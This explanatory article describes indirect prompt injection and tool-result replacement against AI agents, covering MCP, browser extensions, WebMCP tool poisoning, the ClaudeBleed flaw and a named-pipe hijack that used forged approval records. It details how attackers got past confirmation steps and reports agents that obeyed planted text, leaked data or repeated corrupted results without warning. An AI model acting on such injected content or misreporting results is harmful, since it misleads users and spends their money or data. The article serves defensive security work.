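# Indirect prompt injection through poisoned tool responses and spoofed interface state in AI agents

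## How an agent learns about the world through its tools

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gets hostile text into a language model's input and the model acts on it. It matters most for AI agents, which let a model operate tools such as a web browser, a command line or a mail account. In the best-known version, the attacker plants text in a web page or an email and waits for an agent to read it. In a less familiar version, an attacker who already controls a program on the user's machine changes what the agent's tools return, so the agent works with web pages, browser tabs or screen contents that do not exist.

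To see why this is possible, it helps to follow a piece of information on its way into the model.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text (and often images) and outputs text. It cannot open a file or load a web page. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." A separate program, the agent runtime, queries the model, carries out the tool calls that the model outputs, and feeds the results back.

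*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, a user might want an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The user types the request. The runtime combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the model as a prompt.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. Here it outputs a tool call, a short structured request to print the contents of the README.
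3. The runtime executes that command on the user's machine.
4. The runtime appends the output to the prompt, together with the identifier of the call that it answers. This output is the tool result.
5. The runtime sends the longer prompt to the model, which outputs another tool call or an answer.
6. The loop stops when the model outputs a message for the user and no further tool call.

The prompt mostly just grows. In Codex each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, and when the user sends a follow-up message, the runtime includes the tool calls from earlier turns as well. A single turn can run to hundreds of calls. So a false tool result at step three is normally still in the model's input at step forty, next to whatever the model concluded from it. (When the prompt gets too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter stand-in that keeps the gist. Whether a false result survives that will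 depend on the stand-in.)

The model cannot see step 3. Anthropic says its model, Claude, receives a description of each tool and the result it returns, but never the code that runs in between. If the runtime reports that a file is empty, the file is empty as far as the model can tell.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, write this down in a compact form. They split the agent's context at step $t$ into four parts:

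$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\ C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{agent},t},\ C_{\text{env},t})$$

The agent's context at step $t$, $C_t$, contains the rules from the system's developers, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and proposed actions, and the observations from the environment, including all tool results. A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into the model's input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, and the model turns that input into the next action, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$.

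The second formula has no term for the outside world, which affects the agent's next action only through $C_{\text{env},t}$. If a forged tool result contains the same characters as a genuine one, $x_t$ is the same in both cases, and so is the next action. (Models pick their words partly at random, but Zhao and colleagues count the random seed as part of the context, which makes $\Pi$ deterministic.) A model can still flag a result as odd if it clashes with the rest of the context or with what the model learned in training. It can also call another tool to check the result, but that tool's answer arrives through $C_{\text{env}}$ too.

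### One honest exchange

Tools come from many makers, so AI applications need a common format for exchanging data with them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for this. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads across its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. The server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server. Some servers run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages with it through standard input and output streams. Others run elsewhere and communicate over the internet.

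The overview includes a worked example about the weather. With the housekeeping fields stripped out, it comes down to this:

```
REQUEST   id 3   tool: weather_current   location: San Francisco
RESULT    id 3   type: text   "68°F, partly cloudy, humidity 65%"
```

The real messages are in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. The client sends the request, the server looks up the weather and sends the result, and the client uses the number 3 to match the result to the request. The host then adds the result's text to the conversation and queries the model again. The model can now output a sentence for the user about the mild weather in San Francisco.

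A tool result reaches the model as content in its context, like any other. The id matches the result to the request, but nothing in the result shows that a reported temperature came from a thermometer. Results can also hold images, audio, files, or links to files, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, which recommends that clients validate what they receive. The protocol does not cover how the host then passes the material to the model.

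Hosts label tool results as tool results. Under the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the runtime puts the result in a message with the role "user", which also carries the person's own requests, but inside a block with its own type. Codex appends the result as a separate kind of item. These labels help a model tell data apart from instructions, but they are much less help in determining where the data came from, since the runtime attaches the same label to whatever arrives.

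### What an agent can observe of a browser or desktop

A weather report fits in one sentence, whereas a browser window holds far more than that, and there are several ways to turn it into something a model can take in. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, describe the agents that operate a screen as running the same loop as above, where each round begins with a screenshot, the state of the page's code, or other data about the environment. These are the common forms:

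| Observation | What it contains | Which program produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document object model (DOM) | Every element of a page, arranged as a tree, including elements that the page does not display | The browser builds it from the page's code, and scripts in the page can keep changing it |
| Page text | The visible words, without the layout | A browser extension or automation program extracts them from the page |
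| Accessibility tree | The role and name of each element, such as a button with the name "Search" | The browser derives it from the DOM, originally for screen readers; an extension or automation program turns it into text |
| Tab list | An identifier, title and address for each open tab, and which tab is active | The browser keeps track of the tabs; an extension or automation program writes out the list |
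| Screenshot | The pixels of the page or of the whole display | The browser or operating system draws the image; an extension or the runtime captures it |

The accessibility tree is popular with agent builders because it is short and a model can act on it directly. *Snapshots*, part of the documentation for the browser automation tool Playwright, shows the tree for a to-do list with a heading, a text box and a row of checkboxes, one of which has "Buy groceries" beside it. Each element has a short reference code. To tick a box, the model outputs a click command with that box's code. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the developer's application assigns these codes and keeps the table that links each one to a real element on the page. Anthropic's servers cannot detect whether a code is out of date. The application therefore controls both what the model reads about a button and which button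 a click lands on.

Tab lists go through even more steps before they reach the model. The same documentation calls the developer's application the "source of truth" for which tabs exist. The application reports the tabs as structured data, and Anthropic's servers convert that data into lines of text, each with an identifier, a title and an address. The model receives only those lines, which can be produced without a browser.

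In Anthropic's consumer product, the program in this position is a Chrome extension. Anthropic lists the permissions the extension needs from the user, including one to read the text of web pages and another to click, type and take screenshots. When a desktop application works with the extension, software called a bridge relays tool calls in one direction and results in the other.

Screenshots are the main option when a task extends beyond the browser. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* covers agents that operate a whole desktop, and here too the model has no direct connection to the machine. The developer's application captures the screen, sends the image to the model, and translates the model's output into mouse movements and keystrokes. The model specifies a click by its pixel position in the image. If the application shrank the screenshot before sending it, it has to scale that position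 back up before moving the mouse. The model therefore relies on the screenshot both to see what is on the screen and to specify where to click.

These views can disagree even on a legitimate page, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. A drawing canvas, an embedded video or a remote desktop window often has no useful entry in the accessibility tree, so an agent has to rely on the screenshot for it. The tree can also include elements outside the visible part of the page.

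An agent also learns the outcome of its own actions from tool results. After a click, the computer use tool need only return a short text such as "OK". Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after each step. This is sensible advice for catching ordinary errors, but it does less against an attacker who can alter the screenshot.

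### Attackers outside and inside the machine

In direct prompt injection, the user enters hostile instructions into the model's prompt. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund.

In indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions reach the model inside data it reads while doing a task. The user is usually the victim and may never see the text. Zhao and colleagues test email, local files, web posts, code repositories and group chats as carriers. In their notation, direct injection enters through $C_{\text{user}}$ and indirect injection through $C_{\text{env}}$.

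Most research on indirect prompt injection assumes a remote attacker whose content reaches the agent through an uncompromised tool. Jones and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume an adversary who can control web pages, linked files, interface elements and the text that tools return, but cannot compromise the agent platform itself.

Other attackers begin with a foothold, meaning existing access to the user's machine, such as through a running program or a browser extension that the user installed for an unrelated purpose. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that any other extension able to run a script on the claude.ai website could trigger tasks in Anthropic's Chrome extension that targeted the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. In the default mode, the user still had to click an approval box. The flaw let an outside extension start tasks rather than change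 what the tools return, but it shows how limited a foothold can be.

A recurring foothold in this subject is the same-user process, a program that runs with the user's ordinary permissions and without administrator rights. Nearly every program a person opens is one, including the browser and the agent's own application. Desktop operating systems generally do much more to protect a user's files from other users than to isolate that user's programs from each other. *ToolJack* (2026), a study of Claude Desktop by the security firm Preamble, assumes an attacker who controls a same-user process and can also read the memory of the user's applications.

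An attacker with a foothold can use tool-result replacement, which means substituting their own data for what a tool actually returned. A remote attacker cannot do this. If the substituted data contains hostile instructions, the attack is a form of indirect prompt injection. The data may also contain no instructions, only false information such as a wrong number or a tab that doesn't exist.

### Authentic origin and truth

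A user would want to know whether the data in a tool result came unchanged from its stated source and whether what that source reported is true. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Checking where a message came from does not establish whether its content is true. Suppose the temperature in San Francisco is 55°F, but the weather service has a faulty sensor and reports 68°F. If that report reaches the agent unaltered, a perfect check of origin would accept it even though the temperature is wrong. If a program on the user's machine instead replaces the report with its own, giving 55°F under the service's name, the same check would reject it even though the temperature is right.

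A forged tool result usually has false content as well as a false origin, but the two problems call for different remedies. When an attacker plants text on a web page, the site usually did serve that text, so the problem is its content, and comparing it with other sources may help. A replaced tool result did not come from the source it names. It can look more trustworthy than any planted page because the attacker can put a trusted site's name on it. The attacker can also keep most of the genuine content and change a single figure.

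In the attack on browser tabs, both go wrong together. A user with several tabs open asks the agent to summarise them, and the model outputs a call for the tab list. The attacker's program answers in place of the real browser extension and returns a list of invented tabs. When the model outputs calls for the text of those tabs, the program supplies that too. The user's screen doesn't change, but the agent's context now holds a list of titles and addresses in the usual format, and its summary describes pages the user never opened. In Preamble's test on Claude Desktop, the user had four real tabs open and Claude reported two, both invented.

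## How this attack differs from other injection attacks

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a browser agent to check an invoice from a paper supplier and pay it. The agent opens the supplier's web portal, finds a bill for $1,200, compares it with the firm's purchase order, and makes the transfer on the bank's website. An attacker could steal that money in several ways, most of which are called "injection". These attacks enter at different points, and a defense against one is often useless against another.

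### One invoice, five attacks

In direct prompt injection, the bookkeeper is the attacker. Suppose the firm allows the agent to pay only approved suppliers. The bookkeeper types that this rule no longer applies and asks the agent to send $1,200 to a friend's account. The model interprets this message, and the bookkeeper sees all of it because they wrote it. The firm can block the payment with ordinary software outside the model that stores the list of approved suppliers and rejects any other payee, however persuasive the message is.

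In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes the text in advance and leaves it where an agent is likely to read it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and listed ways to deliver the text, including public web pages, emails, imported code, images, and text that a user copies from a hostile site. They found that Bing Chat, when reading a page in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, acted on text that the person viewing the page couldn't see. On the supplier's portal, the attacker might leave a note in a comment field saying that all payments now go to a new account.

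*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who plants instructions before the task starts and then neither observes nor changes anything while the agent runs. The attack spreads its instructions over three pages and sends the agent back to the user's task at the end. With DeepSeek-V3.1, an older open model, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs, so in those runs the user would have seen a finished job. No complete fix exists for this attack, but developers can make it less likely to work and limit the damage when it does.

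SQL injection doesn't require a language model. Programs query databases in SQL, and a carelessly written portal builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL into the search box, and the database runs it, perhaps changing the account number on every invoice. A human reader and an agent would both get the altered invoice. In cross-site scripting (XSS), the attacker saves a script in a portal field, and the next visitor's browser runs it as part of the page. The portal's programmers can fix both flaws completely.

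A banking trojan runs on a bookkeeper's computer and alters pages in the browser as they arrive. When the bookkeeper enters a $1,200 payment by hand, the trojan sends a different sum to a different account, while the screen shows the expected figures. The bank can catch this by confirming the amount and the payee on another device.

Tool-result replacement also uses a program on the bookkeeper's computer, but here the program gives the agent false data. When the agent requests the text of the invoice, the program returns a copy with a different account number or with the amount changed from $1,200 to $2,100. It can also alter the purchase order to match. The bookkeeper's browser may still show the real invoice. The agent needs a way to check that the result came unchanged from the supplier.

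| Attack | Who writes the hostile data, and when | What interprets it | What the user sees | Which repair works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | The user, in the request | The model | Everything | Rules that software enforces outside the model |
| Planted web content | A remote attacker, before the task | The model | Often a finished task | No complete one; limits on what the agent can do |
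| SQL injection or XSS | A remote attacker, through an input field | The database or the browser | An altered page, or nothing unusual | Parameterised queries and escaping |
| Banking trojan | Malware on the user's machine, as the page loads | The browser, then the user | A false page | Confirmation on a separate trusted device |
| Tool-result replacement | A program on the user's machine, as the tool answers | The model | The real page, and the agent's false account of it | Authentication of the source, plus limits on payments |

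### Why SQL injection has a complete repair

Suppose the portal looks up invoices by the supplier's name, which it places between two apostrophes:

```
select * from invoices where supplier = 'Hartley'
```

This breaks for a supplier called O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An attacker exploits this by entering an apostrophe followed by a working command.

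One repair is escaping, which converts the apostrophe into a form that the database reads as part of the name. Websites do the same against XSS with the angle bracket that opens a piece of page code. A parameterised query is more reliable, because the programmer doesn't have to remember which characters are dangerous:

```
select * from invoices where supplier = ?
```

The program hands over the name separately, and the database never reads it as a command, whatever it contains.

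The developer Simon Willison gave this example in 2022, when he named prompt injection. He hoped language models could have something similar, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but didn't know whether anyone could build it. Three years later, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance nobody ever will. A database processes commands and values separately, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers can label some of those tokens as data and train the model to give them less weight, but the labels are part of the same input.

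Ordinary language also has no special character to escape, like the apostrophe in SQL injection. An attacker can write "Please note our new bank details", and an honest supplier might write exactly the same sentence. A filter can block known phrases, but an attacker can reword the message.

Willison argues that a prompt injection defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough, since nobody would trust a database with 99% protection from SQL injection. An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Partial defences can still be worth having, but an agent that can empty a bank account needs other safeguards as well.

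text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, by a browser-security specialist at Microsoft, traces injection attacks to the decision to keep programs and data in the same computer memory, which let attackers smuggle in code as data. Processor makers later added a feature that marks regions of memory as data only. Web pages similarly mix text and scripts, which made cross-site scripting (XSS) possible, and browsers later added similar protections. In both cases, engineers could add the boundary afterwards because the machine already processed code and data differently.

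### False data without an instruction

Even an agent that perfectly separates instructions from data can be misled by a tampered invoice. The agent is supposed to take the amount and the account number from the invoice, so if an attacker changes only the account number, the agent can pay the wrong person even while ignoring every instruction in the document.

The altered invoice would also pass the usual format checks, which compare a tool result with a schema. A schema is a set of rules for the result's shape, for example that the amount must be a number and the due date must be a date. Both $1,200 and $2,100 satisfy the rule for the amount. A scanner that looks for injected commands would find none, because the attacker didn't write any.

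*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attacker a "Man-in-the-Tool". The paper's test software sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' answers. In one experiment, agents judged factual claims after a search that returned some false passages. Passages in the flat style of a news agency misled them most, producing wrong verdicts in 55% of cases, compared with 42% for a formal style full of citations and 37% for rumour. The five models tested are now old, so the percentages are probably out of date, but an attacker forging an invoice would still want it to look ordinary.

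Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested data-analysis agents with tools that ran without an error but returned plausible wrong answers. Task success with a GPT model fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. An ordinary retry helped when only one answer was false, but when the tool kept returning false answers, agents sometimes checked and then adopted the wrong answer anyway. An attacker with a foothold can easily falsify every answer, because each retry passes through the same compromised program. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) documents agents that questioned a corrupted result, even mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the corrupted one without a warning.

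The invoice lacks source authentication, meaning evidence that the supplier's portal produced it and that nobody changed it afterwards. A digital signature could provide that evidence, as long as the program on the bookkeeper's computer can't also sign as the supplier.

### The confused deputy

The idea that a program can misuse its authority on behalf of the wrong person is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

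Hardy couldn't find a faulty line in the compiler. The problem was that it had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular file. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users who want debugging output give the compiler a capability for the output file, but they can't give it one for the billing file if they have no right to that file.

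An agent with the bookkeeper's bank login is in a similar position when text from a stranger influences how it uses that login. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do with ordinary software, since the confusion itself will remain. (Researchers have also applied Hardy's term to agents that click on altered screenshots.)

Hardy's remedy, capabilities, works in part against this attack. Suppose the bookkeeper's request came with permission to pay only one supplier's known account, up to $1,500. A forged invoice with another account number would then fail, and so would an instruction planted on the portal. A dishonest supplier might still get a forged invoice for $1,450 paid to the right account, though the capability would limit the damage. In that case the agent uses the bookkeeper's authority for the bookkeeper's purpose but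 relies on false facts, so it isn't confused about whose authority it has.

### Banking trojans and web injects

Trojans such as Zeus and SpyEye did to people roughly what tool-result replacement does to agents. *The evolution of webinjects* (Boutin, 2014) explains that they attached themselves to the browser's internal functions, where they could read a form before the browser encrypted it and change a page before the browser displayed it. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-browser attack. The encrypted connection to the bank was genuine, but it ended inside the browser, where the trojan was.

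The trojan's configuration file listed the web addresses to target and the content to insert, called a "web inject". The trojan downloaded this file from the attacker's server, so the attacker could switch to another bank without reinfecting victims. One seller offered web injects for about $100 each.

The simplest ones added a box to the bank's page that asked for personal details. More advanced ones made transfers on their own, removed them from the list of transactions and changed the displayed balance to hide them. Another kind inflated the displayed balance, told the customer that someone had sent them money by mistake, and asked them to send it back. That version closely resembles a forged tool result, because the customer made the transfer knowingly and for an honest reason, but relied on a false balance.

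In 2012 the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, advised banks to assume that every customer's PC was infected. Krebs on Security (2012) quoted its recommendation to check the value and destination of certain transactions with the customer "via a trusted channel, on a trusted device", such as a card reader with its own screen. A one-time code alone wasn't enough, because the trojan could wait for the customer to type the code and then use it for a different transfer. Criminals also attacked the second device. Boutin describes web injects that persuaded customers to install phone malware that forwarded the bank's text messages.

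Confirming a payment on a second device also helps when an agent makes the payment, but it offers less protection. A customer who has just typed $1,200 knows which figure should appear on the card reader, but a bookkeeper who has delegated the whole job to an agent may never have looked at the invoice. A request to approve $2,100 for the usual paper supplier could seem normal. The second device would show the payment correctly, but the bookkeeper would need a reliable copy of the bill to check the amount. An unfamiliar payee would be easier to spot.

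### Websites that serve agents a different page

A foothold lets an attacker show the agent one thing and the user another. A website can do this remotely to a limited extent, because it can often tell agents from people. Many agents give a name in the User-Agent string, a line of text that identifies the visitor's software, and others show traces of the automation tools they run on.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a site that showed people ordinary programming documentation but showed agents a request for a secret stored on the user's machine. The coding agent Cursor complied with the request under all three models tested, which have since been superseded. The test covered only one site and one agent.

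A dishonest supplier could use the same method to show the bookkeeper a bill for $1,200 and the agent a bill for $2,100. Unlike a program on the bookkeeper's machine, the supplier could not alter the bank's pages or the firm's own purchase order. A signature check would accept the false bill because it came from the supplier's own site.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often popular sites treat agents differently in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. They fetched pages from 4,705 sites, changing only the name the visitor declared. The names included Chrome and ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's page fetcher uses. 74% of sites served ChatGPT-User the same page as Chrome, 21% refused it and 5% served something different. Much of that 5% has little to do with AI, because an invented bot name also received altered pages on 2.9% of sites.

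They found only four sites that served AI agents text addressed to AI systems and omitted it from the browser's version. Three were documentation sites. The fourth, a major news publisher, showed a bank's sponsored text to AI agents but not to people or Google's crawler. This suggests that deliberate deception of agents is rare on well-known sites. It is weaker evidence about sites built as traps, and the method would mostly miss a site that deceives only agents with a verified identity.

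Chen and colleagues recommend that AI search services also fetch a page as an ordinary browser and flag text that appears only in the agent's copy. This is a sensible check on a remote site, but if both copies arrive through a compromised machine, the attacker can alter both.

### Page scripts that change an agent's tools

WebMCP is a proposed browser interface that would let a website offer tools directly to an agent. Instead of looking for the "Pay" button on the portal, the agent would call a payment tool that the page provides. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft, not a formal web standard. As of August 2026, the architecture group of W3C, the web's main standards organisation, had not yet delivered its review, according to W3C minutes (2026).

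Commercial web pages often load advertising or analytics scripts from other companies, and these scripts can also offer tools. Huang's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025) lists tool descriptions and tool outputs as routes for injection. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), Lee, Chang and colleagues tested a hostile script against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the false tool and task data reached the attacker.

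When the script took over the name of a legitimate tool, the attack succeeded in 94% or 100% of runs, depending on the method. The agents then usually failed the user's task, which might alert the user. When the script left the real tools alone and added one whose description presented it as a required step, the attack succeeded in only 59% of runs, but the agents completed the user's task in 81%. Older models were more vulnerable to the misleading description, which succeeded in 74% of their runs. Newer models were barely better than older ones against the takeovers, where the false tool's legitimate name gave them little sign of an attack.

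This resembles tool-result replacement because the false tool also writes its own results. Lee and colleagues note that a real attacker could return a convincing success message, and the agent would continue as if the supplier had been paid. The script can run without the attacker first compromising the machine, but it is mostly confined to the page that loaded it and can't rewrite the bank's site in another tab.

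Lee and colleagues prevented takeovers by recording the origin of each tool and rejecting any second tool with the same name from a different origin. They countered misleading descriptions by restricting the data that third-party tools could receive. Successful attacks dropped to zero in both cases, even though the agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts. The tests used a stand-in for WebMCP with simulated checks, so results in a real browser may differ. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends limiting an agent to the sites relevant to its task and asking the user to confirm actions.

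### Old web flaws in agentic browsers

Agents can also bring back attacks that browser makers had largely contained. In cross-site request forgery, another confused deputy attack, a hostile page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to a different site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login automatically, so the other site accepts the request.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits reproduced this pattern in several browsers with built-in agents. They don't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. Planted text led an agent to fetch personal data from a site where the user was logged in and leak it through a web request. Another page caused the agent to log the user into an account controlled by the attacker, where the user might enter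 private information. In a third attack, which the researchers compare to XSS, a planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

Flaws in the websites themselves also remain. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested 44 known vulnerabilities in web applications that a malicious user could reach only through an AI agent. In their main setup, 91% remained exploitable. The choice of agent changed this share by at most 4.5 percentage points, but it ranged from 39% to 95% depending on the design of the interface between agent and application. If the supplier's portal is open to SQL injection, its owner still has to fix it.

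For agentic browsers, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data. The agent would keep a list of every site whose content it has read. With one site on the list, it could send requests only to that site, and with two or more it could send none. This would stop the leaks, but it would also stop the bookkeeper's agent from reading an invoice on the portal and paying it at the bank, so a usable version would need exceptions. The list also has to be accurate, and if the agent takes a site's name from the tool result, a program that forges the result can choose what gets listed.

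## Where an attacker on the machine can change the agent's data

When the bookkeeper's agent reads an invoice, the text passes through several programs between the supplier's website and the model. An attacker on the machine can alter the text at most points along the way, but the access they need and the data they can reach vary a lot from point to point.

### From the website to the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can operate a browser through Anthropic's Chrome extension. The text of an invoice then takes roughly this route:

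1. The supplier's website sends the page, and the browser builds the DOM from it.
2. Other extensions with access to the site can run their own scripts in the page and edit the DOM.
3. Anthropic's extension extracts the text.
4. The extension passes the text to the bridge, which runs outside the browser.
5. The bridge sends it over a local channel, a connection between programs on the same machine.
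6. An MCP server (the "tool server" in the table below) returns the text as a tool result.
7. The agent runtime adds the result to the prompt and sends it to the model.

As in attacks by banking trojans, encryption protects the text only until it reaches the browser. After that, each program relies on the one before it to pass the text on unchanged. Settings stored on the disk also matter because they determine which sites the agent may use and which program acts as the bridge.

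| Point on the route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can read or change | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page as rendered | Control of the site, or of a script that it loads | The text, labels and layout of that page | Pages from other sites, and the browser's list of tabs |
| Another browser extension | The user installs it, and it has access to the site | Pages on every site it has access to, including the text boxes of AI chat sites | Files, other programs, and the side panel of the agent's extension |
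| The agent's own extension | A malicious update, or a flaw in the extension | Page text, tab lists, screenshots and site approvals | Results from tools outside the browser |
| Local channel | A same-user process that can connect to it | The browser, by sending commands to the agent's tools and reading the replies | Replies to the agent's own commands |
| Bridge | A same-user process that takes the bridge's place | Every browser result on its way to the agent | Results from tools that don't use the bridge |
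| Tool server | A malicious server that the user installs, or control of a genuine one | The descriptions and results of that server's tools | Results from other servers |
| Agent runtime | A process that can change the runtime's code, memory or settings | The whole prompt, including the user's request and every tool result | The model itself, and checks that run on other machines |
| Stored settings | A same-user process that can edit the user's files | Site approvals, and the choice of bridge program | Settings that the application verifies before using them |

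The table covers only what each kind of access provides directly, but an attacker can often use one kind to get another. For example, a program that can edit the user's files may be able to change which bridge starts.

### What a browser extension can do to a page

An extension's content script runs inside web pages. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) explain in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* that a content script can read a page's DOM and change the page's text, forms and layout. The extension has to declare in advance which sites its scripts run on, and some extensions declare all sites.

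An extension with access to the supplier's portal could therefore change $1,200 to $2,100 before the agent's extension reads the page. The bookkeeper would also see the wrong figure if they looked, but Claude opens its own tabs for browser tasks, and someone who has delegated the job may not be watching them.

Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 Chrome extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 malicious ones (2.8%) that nobody had reported before. Adding 187 from earlier public reports gave them 341 malicious extensions, 29 of which posed as generative AI tools.

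One of these, Supersonic AI, offered to write email replies and summaries. It sent the content of any email the user opened, including one with a login code, to an outside server. Another copied the look of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and did answer questions. Its first two versions were harmless, but a later update added the malicious code. A third sent users' questions to the attacker's server before forwarding them to the search service Perplexity, so users still got their answers.

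These extensions stole data or redirected users. None of the cases Seetharam and colleagues describe involves altering a page to mislead an agent. Some of the extensions also had few users, such as Supersonic AI with 26 and the DeepSeek imitation with about 350. So the study is good evidence that attackers can get malicious extensions into Google's store, but much weaker evidence that anyone uses them to alter what an agent sees.

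Attackers can also take over an extension that people already trust. Seetharam and colleagues recount a 2024 campaign in which attackers used phishing to take over extension developers' accounts and then published malicious updates. An attacker who did this to an agent's own extension would control everything the extension reported about the browser.

Google's current rules for extensions, Manifest V3, make some of this harder by banning code downloaded after installation and replacing a feature that let extensions modify network traffic in transit. But content scripts can still edit pages, which is enough to display a false invoice.

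### Extensions that write to an AI system

An extension can also alter the user's prompts. The prompt box is usually part of the web page, so a content script can read it or write in it. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how the security company altered prompts this way in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 2025.

In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension opened a background tab, entered a question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat. In the Gemini demonstration, it used the side-panel assistant in Gmail and Google Docs, which can search all the mail and files the user can access. The attack worked even when the panel was closed.

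The model receives the attacker's text as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust tool results wouldn't help here.

LayerX, which sells browser security, emphasises that its extension had no special permissions, which makes it harder to spot with tools that rate extensions by their permissions. The extension still has to declare where its scripts run. LayerX also reports that 99% of business users have at least one browser extension and 53% have more than ten.

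In April 2026 LayerX reported a related flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension accepted messages from any script running on the claude.ai website without checking who had put the script there. Another extension could therefore give Claude arbitrary instructions, such as to send an email or share a file.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX eventually got past this by repeatedly sending generic approvals. The researchers also couldn't see Claude's replies, because its side panel runs separately from the web page, so they had to look for effects such as a sent email. Claude consistently refused some actions, including sharing company-owned Google Drive files with outsiders.

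The researchers' extension then changed the page Claude saw, removing words such as "private" and renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback". When they told Claude to click the renamed button, it shared the file. This is much closer to the attack on the bookkeeper, because a local program altered the page and led the agent to misjudge an action. LayerX published demonstrations but no success rates, so it isn't clear how reliably the attack works.

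Anthropic's first fix added an approval step in the side panel, which other extensions can't click. LayerX got around it by starting a session in the mode where Claude acts without asking. Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, but Manifold Security found that other extensions could still trigger these with a simulated click, because Anthropic's extension didn't check whether a person had clicked. The Hacker News confirmed this by inspecting the code of version 1.0.80 and reported that no patch was available as of 14 July 2026.

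The limit to nine tasks still matters. An attacker can no longer write the instructions through this route, only choose from Anthropic's list.

### Origin's study of the local channel

Claude's extension has to exchange data with programs outside the browser, which gave attackers another opening. In *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension*, Hand (2026) describes finding it at the security company Origin while reviewing how programs on a workstation communicate.

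The channel was a named pipe, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. Windows restricted full access to the user's own programs and those with administrator or system rights. The bridge at the other end rejected connections from other machines but didn't check which program was connecting. It accepted up to five connections at once, so a hostile program could connect alongside Claude Code without disturbing it. Hand found an equivalent channel with the same access rules on macOS.

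Hand could use the pipe to call the same browser tools that Claude uses. These tools can run scripts in a page, read its contents, take screenshots, click, type and open other addresses. A process running under the user's account could therefore do almost anything the user could do in the browser, including on sites where the user was already logged in.

The remaining obstacle was that the extension asks the user for approval the first time a tool tries to act on a site. After Hand approved a test site, the tools worked there. He then found that the extension stored the approval as an ordinary record on the disk, with no signature or other evidence that the user had agreed.

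He added a record for a site he had never approved, then restarted the browser. The tools now worked on that site without a permission prompt. An approval also covers every tool, so a user who approves a site to get a summary of it also allows scripts and form filling there.

Hand suggests giving each legitimate program a session token that it would have to present before using the tools. He also suggests signing the stored approvals and, ideally, checking them on Anthropic's servers. If a hostile program can read the token or the signing key from the user's files or another program's memory, it can pass the corresponding check too. Anthropic closed the report because the attack requires code already running on the machine.

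### Commanding the tools and falsifying their reports

Hand showed how to send commands to the browser tools, but not how to falsify the data they return to the agent. These are easy to confuse because they involve the same channel.

Suppose Hand's program runs on the bookkeeper's computer. It can open the supplier's portal, read the invoice and click "Pay". The replies go back to the program that sent the commands, and no language model is involved. The bookkeeper may lose money, but the program hasn't changed the data the agent receives. If Claude Code requests the same invoice a minute later, it gets the genuine text.

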